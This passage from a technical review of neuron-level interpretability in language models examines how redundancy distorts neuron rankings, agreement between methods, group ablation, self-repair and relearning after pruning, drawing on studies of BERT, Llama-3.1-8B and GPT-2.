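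If a feature's rank falls when real copies of it are added but not when shuffled copies are, the method ranks features lower for being redundant. A ridge probe with a penalty of 0.1 and one column each for A, B and C would fail this test, because adding one copy of A moves A below B, and adding a second moves it below C as well.

The test is less sensitive for a column that already has duplicates. Adding a fifth copy of A to the usual four lowers each weight from 0.146 to 0.118, about 19%, whereas duplicating a column that has no copies nearly halves its weight. A small change can therefore mean either that the method handles copies well or that credit was already split among several copies.

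With a lasso probe, the original unit may keep its whole weight or lose all of it to the copy, so the researcher should repeat the test with different noise and count how often the original's weight drops to zero. A method that clusters units first should put the copy in the original's group and leave the rank unchanged. Scores computed for each unit separately always pass, because they don't depend on other columns.

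In a similar experiment on simulated data, Hamer and Dupont compared groups of one feature with groups of ten highly correlated features, using a group lasso that kept or dropped whole groups. The total importance of each group stayed roughly constant, while each feature's share shrank in proportion to the group's size.

### Agreement between ranking methods

Researchers can also check whether different methods find the same neurons from the same data. Nobody has a list of correct answers, so *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* uses agreement between methods instead, on the hypothesis that neurons found by several methods are more informative than others.

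The study compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, three language models with 12 layers of 768 neurons each. The concepts were 20 parts of speech, 3 semantic tags and 10 tags for positions within phrases. For each concept, the researchers took the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from layers 1, 6 and 12, and scored every method in two ways:

- *Average overlap* is the number of neurons that two methods share, divided by the number that either selects, averaged over all the other methods.
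- *NeuronVote* has the other methods vote, with more points for neurons nearer the top of their lists. The score is the overlap between the method's own neurons and the winners of that vote.

The table gives the results for parts of speech in BERT.

| Method | Basis of the ranking | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | Difference in mean activation | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | Probe weight | 0.258 | 0.514 |
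| Lasso | Probe weight | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| IoU | Overlap between words that strongly activate the neuron and words with the concept | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Ridge | Probe weight | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian | Greedy selection | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random order | – | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Probeless had the highest NeuronVote score for parts of speech in eight of the nine combinations of model and layer. In BERT, the top neurons from Probeless and the elastic net overlapped by up to 66 percent, and those from the elastic net and the lasso by up to 64 percent. Ridge's overlap with any other method never exceeded 29 percent, so the study's main figure of over 60 percent applies only to some pairs of methods.

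Between layers 6 and 12 of BERT, the elastic net's NeuronVote score fell from 0.544 to 0.391, while Probeless's fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. In the last layer of RoBERTa, ridge scored 0.510 and the lasso 0.350. The researchers suggest that last-layer neurons are highly correlated, which would suit ridge better than the lasso. This fits how the two penalties treat duplicate features, but the researchers inferred the correlation from the scores rather than measuring it.

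Methods with the same bias will agree with each other, and the researchers acknowledge that a "lobby" of similar methods could skew the vote. In the six-feature example, suppose four methods each pick two columns. Ridge and the elastic net both pick B and C, greedy selection picks B and one copy of A, and separate scoring picks that same copy of A and another copy of A. Ridge and the elastic net win the vote, although both miss A, the strongest signal. Their average overlap with the other methods is 0.44, compared with 0.33 for greedy selection and 0.11 for separate scoring.

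The study defends its vote on the grounds that it includes methods of different kinds, and that similar methods such as ridge and the lasso did not always agree. This makes it less likely that the result simply reflects similar methods voting together, but it does not show that the methods that agreed were right. Agreement between Probeless and the lasso is more persuasive than agreement between the lasso and the elastic net, because copies of a feature affect Probeless and the lasso differently. But all the methods saw the same examples and could share the same sampling errors, so a vote cannot replace resampling.

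Redundancy also distorts the vote in the other direction, lowering scores because two copies of a neuron count as different neurons. Greedy selection can therefore find the same signals as Probeless but select mostly different neurons. This may partly explain the Gaussian method's low score, which the researchers link to its tendency to memorise the task. Repeating the vote with groups of correlated neurons, or with an index that counts substitutes as matches, would show how much of the disagreement comes only from methods picking different copies.

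### Consistency across inputs

In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of consistency, namely whether a neuron contributes steadily across inputs from one domain, such as Python programming. At each token, they measure how much the neuron adds to its module's output in the direction of that output. They then rank neurons by a cautious estimate of the average contribution, which is lower when the contribution varies a lot or there are few observations.

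A neuron can score well on this measure even if its rank would change with another set of inputs. The cautious estimate treats every token as an independent observation. But the 98,560 tokens that Qwen3-4B generated for one coding benchmark came from 378 problems, and tokens in the same answer are related, so the estimate probably understates the ranking's uncertainty. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by setting the top 1 percent of neurons in each feed-forward layer to zero and measuring how selectively this harmed coding. Selectivity rose and fell irregularly with small samples and was highest with all 378 problems. They did not report whether different samples of problems selected the same neurons.

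Their scores can also divide credit among neurons. Within a module, the contributions at each token add up to the length of the module's output vector, so if four neurons equally share the work that one neuron could do, each gets a quarter of the score that neuron would get. This division comes from the network itself rather than from refitting, but a ranking of single neurons can still place all the members of an important group low on the list.

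## Testing redundant units by removing them together

When several units do the same job, ablating one may leave the network's output unchanged. Ablating the whole group can show that the job matters, but the researcher has to find the group first. The network's response to an ablation may also look like redundancy but have a different cause.

### Why removing one unit at a time fails

Suppose any one of k units is enough to produce an output, which scores 1 if it is intact and 0 if it is lost. Removing a single unit leaves the score at 1 because the others remain, so the unit's measured effect is 0. Keeping only that unit also leaves the score at 1, compared with 0 when all k units are removed, so by this test its effect is 1.

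A unit's Shapley value, its average contribution over all orders of adding the units, lies between these extremes. The k units in a group share the credit equally, like the copies of A in the six-feature example, so each gets 1/k. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that two models that always give the same response get 1/2 each.

A Shapley value of 1/k doesn't show that the units are redundant. Interchangeable units have equal Shapley values, and the values always add up to the total effect, so each of k interchangeable units gets 1/k of that effect whether one unit is enough or all are needed. The table shows three cases with four units.

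| | Effect of removing one | Output with only one kept | Shapley value of each | Effect of removing all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Any two are enough | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| All four are needed | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

When any two units are enough, both single-unit tests make every unit look useless. The output changes only when the researcher removes at least three units.

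*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) argues that Shapley values credit duplicated solutions more fairly when training language models, because leaving out one duplicate at a time underestimates their combined value. This is a good reason to use Shapley values for dividing credit, but a researcher who wants to know whether four neurons back each other up has to compare removing each one alone with removing them together.

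Testing every combination is feasible only for a few units. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs. Researchers therefore need a way to choose candidate groups before removing any units.

### Finding groups of neurons that act together

Shilov, Fel and colleagues describe one way to do this in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. Their method needs no list of concepts. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about half a million chosen to cover things like code and quiz questions. It has four steps:

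1. For each prompt, score every feed-forward neuron by |h · ∂log p/∂h|, where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the network's top prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word). This estimates how much log p would change if h were zero. Keep the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
2. Connect two neurons if they make the top five on the same prompts far more often than their separate frequencies predict.
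3. Divide the resulting graph into *communities*, groups of neurons with strong connections to each other, using a standard algorithm called Leiden. Repeat this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and keep communities of up to 128 neurons.
4. Ablate the communities on another 10 million prompts to test what they do.

For example, if two neurons each make the top five on 1 percent of 10 million prompts, both would make it on about 1,000 prompts by chance. The second step requires a count at least 8 standard deviations above that, or about 1,250.

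The researchers checked the scores from the first step against neurons in layer 18 that an earlier study had linked to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 61 to 93 percent of these arithmetic neurons, depending on the task.

The ablation tests use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the network makes the same prediction with and without the ablation. If the network was originally certain of a word, a divergence of 0.2 means that the word's probability has fallen to about 82 percent, and 0.7 means about 50 percent. A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests within the same set of layers:

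- *Necessity*: setting the community's neurons to zero causes a divergence of at least 0.7.
- *Sufficiency*: setting all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers to zero causes a divergence of at most 0.2.
- *Layer necessity*: setting all the feed-forward neurons in those layers to zero, including the community, causes a divergence of at least 0.7.

The last test checks that the prediction depends on those layers, since otherwise keeping almost any neurons would preserve the prediction. The researchers excluded 17 "always on" neurons from the communities and left them active in the sufficiency and layer tests. These neurons were among the most influential on more than 20 percent of prompts.

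Communities explained 10.3 percent of the held-out prompts in at least one layer, 8.7 percent in at least four layers and 3.3 percent in at least twelve. Communities with 16 neurons or fewer were enough to explain about 6.7 percent. These explanations are partial, because the attention layers and the feed-forward neurons in all other layers remain active.

A prompt counts as explained if any one of thousands of communities passes, so some prompts will count by chance. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities while preserving each community's size and layers. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled communities explained about 3 percent of prompts, while the real ones explained 9.9 percent. About seven percentage points of the coverage therefore depend on which neurons the method groups together.

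In the same experiment, the researchers also built communities from the most active neurons, without using gradients. These communities explained only 2.5 to 2.7 percent of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. The researchers did not test grouping neurons by correlated activity, but the result suggests that a neuron's activity level is a poor indicator of its influence on a particular prediction.

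The method can also miss redundancy. Its first step scores neurons one at a time. When many neurons support a prediction so strongly that a small change in any one makes no difference, they may all score low. A community also fails the necessity test if neurons outside it can fully replace it, so two communities that could each do the same computation alone would both fail. The coverage figure therefore leaves out the most redundant computations.

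### Six neurons for words after "an"

One community of six neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact network's top prediction was "essential", with a probability of 75 percent. Removing all six neurons changed the top prediction to "crucial", with a probability of 33 percent.

On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", setting the community's six neurons to zero caused a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons made almost no difference. Keeping the six neurons and four always-on ones, but zeroing the rest of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in those layers, caused a median divergence of only 0.053.

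They tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts to see how the function is distributed among them. The other neurons in those layers stayed at zero, except for the always-on ones. The table gives the mean divergence for some of these subsets.

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
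| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons raises the divergence by about 0.01 at most, so all six would look unimportant in a ranking by single removals. Removing all six together raises it by 4.5. The neuron in layer 14 performs most of the function by itself, but the other five can replace it almost perfectly.

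The neurons in layers 2, 8 and 13 together do much worse than the one in layer 14 alone, so the neurons are not exact copies. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern *redundant voting*, meaning that the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace each other. A change in layer 14 cannot affect neurons in earlier layers, because information only flows forwards. The other five neurons must therefore already have been contributing, though later layers may amplify their contributions.

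Other communities have much less redundancy. One community of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 copies names from earlier in the text, such as the filename "Delta.exe" in a passage about malware. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so removing neurons one at a time would be enough to identify it.

Both sets of results come from networks in which the researchers had set the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers to zero. In the intact network, some of those neurons might compensate for a missing member, so 7.37 may overstate how critical the copying neuron normally is. The researchers also chose prompts on which the whole community had passed the tests. This choice guarantees a low divergence when all the members are active and a high one when all are removed, but it does not guarantee the redundancy between those extremes.

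The method scored and ablated neurons only at the final token of each prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons may read the numbers at earlier positions and others may add them at the end, and the method could find only the neurons that add them. The grouping algorithm also puts each neuron in only one community at each setting, so it can separate neurons that work together.

### Removing clusters of neurons

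In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) compared removing individually selected neurons with removing whole clusters in GPT-2 large, an older language model with 774 million parameters. In one experiment, they looked for neurons associated with gender. They averaged the network's final-layer vectors across 2,000 male-stereotyped biographies, did the same for female-stereotyped ones, and fed each average back into the network as an input.

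They then zeroed one neuron at a time and estimated how this changed the probabilities of gendered words such as "he", "father", "she" and "mother". The top male neurons were those that affected male words much more than female ones, and the top female neurons were those that did the opposite. They clustered neurons that had similar activations in response to an average vector, and removed the cluster whose neurons had the largest average effect on the target words.

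Each removal was tested by giving the network biographies of men and women and checking whether it assigned more probability to a masculine or a feminine next word. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the more probable gender matched the person's.

| Neurons removed | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| Top male neuron | 69.2 | 98.6 | 83.9 |
| Top 11 male neurons | 5.0 | 99.2 | 52.1 |
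| Top female neuron | 97.6 | 13.9 | 55.8 |
| Top 11 female neurons | 96.5 | 2.9 | 49.7 |
| Cluster of 10 | 63.7 | 40.8 | 52.2 |
| Cluster of 33 | 42.7 | 40.5 | 41.6 |
| Cluster of 100 | 16.8 | 9.7 | 13.3 |

Kavuri and colleagues interpret the number in each cluster's label as the number of neurons removed. But they describe their method as varying the number of clusters, so the cluster sizes are uncertain.

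Removing individually selected neurons affected one gender, while removing clusters affected both. Removing the 11 male neurons lowered average accuracy by the same amount as removing the cluster of 10, but removing the 11 did so by making the network choose "female" for almost everyone. The individual ranking subtracted each neuron's effect on the other gender's words and the cluster ranking did not, so this difference doesn't show that clustering is worse at finding gender neurons.

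The experiment doesn't test redundancy either. Two neurons with similar activations on one input may behave quite differently on others, so these clusters are not groups of units with correlated activity. Some neurons also seem to have had little backup, since removing a single female neuron reduced accuracy for women from 95.1 to 13.9 percent.

The lowest cluster results are difficult to explain as lost information. The network has to choose between two genders, so without any information about a person's gender, its accuracy should average about 50 percent. With the cluster of 100 removed, it chose the wrong gender 87 percent of the time. Kavuri and colleagues suggest that the clusters contain neurons that connect gender with pronouns, but removing that connection should also leave accuracy near 50 percent. The ablation may have damaged the network in a way that has little to do with where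 it stores gender.

### When later layers compensate

Redundancy is one reason a network's output can stay about the same, or recover, after a unit is removed. The table distinguishes redundancy from two processes that researchers can mistake for it.

| | What makes up for the lost unit | Do the weights change? | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy from the start | Other units that already do the same job | No | Their contributions are the same before and after the ablation |
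| Self-repair | Later layers that respond to the loss at once | No | Their contributions change as soon as the unit is gone |
| Relearning | Units that take over the job during further training | Yes | The output fails at first and recovers with training |

*Self-repair* happens within a single run of the network. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the network uses the final total to score possible next tokens. A layer's *direct effect* is what its output adds to a token's score. Its *total effect* is how much the score changes when a researcher ablates the layer and runs all the later layers on the changed total.

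In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a language model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and ablated one layer at a time. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct one, although one might expect it to be larger because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of an input.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, a later attention layer contributed more to the correct answer in their examples. Some later feed-forward layers that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70 percent of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, which other researchers had suspected was the reason networks learn to compensate.

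The feed-forward layers can partly offset a removal even when no unit acts as a backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one component raises a token's score by x and a later one lowers it by 0.7x in response. If a researcher removes the first component, the second no longer lowers the score, so the net drop is only 0.3x. The first component may then appear to have a partial substitute, although no other unit does its job.

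Networks also cancel some of their own contributions in normal use. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other on nearly all tokens in five of the seven families of open language models they studied, including Llama 3. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction. Some of the apparent repair after an ablation may therefore occur because the next layer no longer makes its usual correction.

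Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in several families of models by removing single attention heads, the parts that make up an attention layer, on ordinary text. The models compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

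The neurons that compensated also varied from token to token. For one head in a small model, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token. No neuron appeared in more than 16 percent of these lists, so ablating one fixed group of neurons would not remove the head's backups.

Backup units that act only after an ablation are easy to miss because they may be inactive when the network runs normally. If so, neither correlated activity nor gradients from normal runs would link them to the units they replace. A researcher could look for them by ablating the first unit, rescoring the remaining units, and then also ablating the units that now score highest.

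### Relearning after pruning

Relearning requires further training. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all the neurons in each model by how relevant they were to place names, using the Probeless score, which measures differences in mean activation. They then pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero, and retrained the model.

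In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, pruning reduced the model's score on the task from 0.937 to 0.034, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Retraining raised the score to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight. The last layer originally had the highest concentration of neurons associated with place names. After retraining, layer 4 of 6 had the highest, even after adjusting for the number of unpruned neurons in each layer.

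The recovery shows that the remaining neurons could learn the task, but not that they already contained a second copy of the information. Retraining used labelled examples of the same kind as the original training, so the model could have relearned the task from them. A researcher could test for redundancy by recording the remaining neurons' activations in the original model and training a probe on them. An accurate probe would show that those neurons carried the information before pruning.

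The results for another model, DistilGPT2, also cast doubt on how well the ranking identified the neurons that mattered. Pruning the top-ranked half lowered the model's score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The random half mattered far more to the task, yet Lo and colleagues interpret the smaller drop as confirmation that they had removed important features.

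One possible reason is that the two halves came from different layers. At most 1 percent of the top-ranked neurons in DistilGPT2 were in the earliest layer, which all the other layers depend on. A random half would include about half of that layer. The comparison may therefore reflect damage to the earliest layer more than anything about place names.

Lo and colleagues conclude that pruning an unwanted concept may not remove it permanently if someone retrains the model. They acknowledge that larger models may recover differently.

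### Unnatural activations

A common objection to ablation is that it creates combinations of activations that no input would produce, so the network may behave erratically. Zero may be far from a unit's usual value, and zeroing many units at once can move the network further from its normal state.

Rushing and Nanda identified one way that removing a unit can falsely suggest redundancy. Before a transformer scores the next token, it divides the running total of its units' outputs by a measure of the total's size. Removing a unit usually makes the total smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which one attention head contributes 0.5, and removing the head enlarges the rest by 2 percent. The score becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other unit has changed its behaviour.

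They roughly estimate that this rescaling may account for up to about 30 percent of self-repair on average. For one head, they compared three kinds of ablation on the tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. Setting the head's output to zero enlarged the other contributions on all of these tokens, replacing it with its average did so on 99 percent, and replacing it with its output on unrelated text did so on 91 percent.

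Researchers have several alternatives to setting units to zero:

- *Mean ablation* replaces a unit's activation with its average over many inputs.
- *Resample ablation* replaces it with the activation from another input. The result depends on which input the researcher picks, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts.
- Freezing the normalisation keeps the divisor at its original value, which prevents the rescaling.
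- *Path patching* changes a unit's output only along chosen connections, leaving the rest of the network with the original value.

When resampling a group of redundant units, it makes sense to take all the replacement values from the same alternative input, so that they stay consistent with each other, as in normal use. Resampling only one unit, or drawing each value from a different input, would give the units inconsistent values, which may never happen on real text.

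The objection applies more to the necessity tests in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* than to the sufficiency test. General damage makes the sufficiency test harder to pass, so it is unlikely to explain why six neurons and a few always-on ones could preserve the prediction after "an". But it makes the necessity tests easier to pass. The comparison with six random neurons only partly addresses this problem, because many random neurons are probably almost inactive on a given prompt, and setting them to zero changes little. A stricter control would remove six neurons that are as active as the community's members. Repeating the necessity tests with activations from other prompts would show how far the results depend on using zero.
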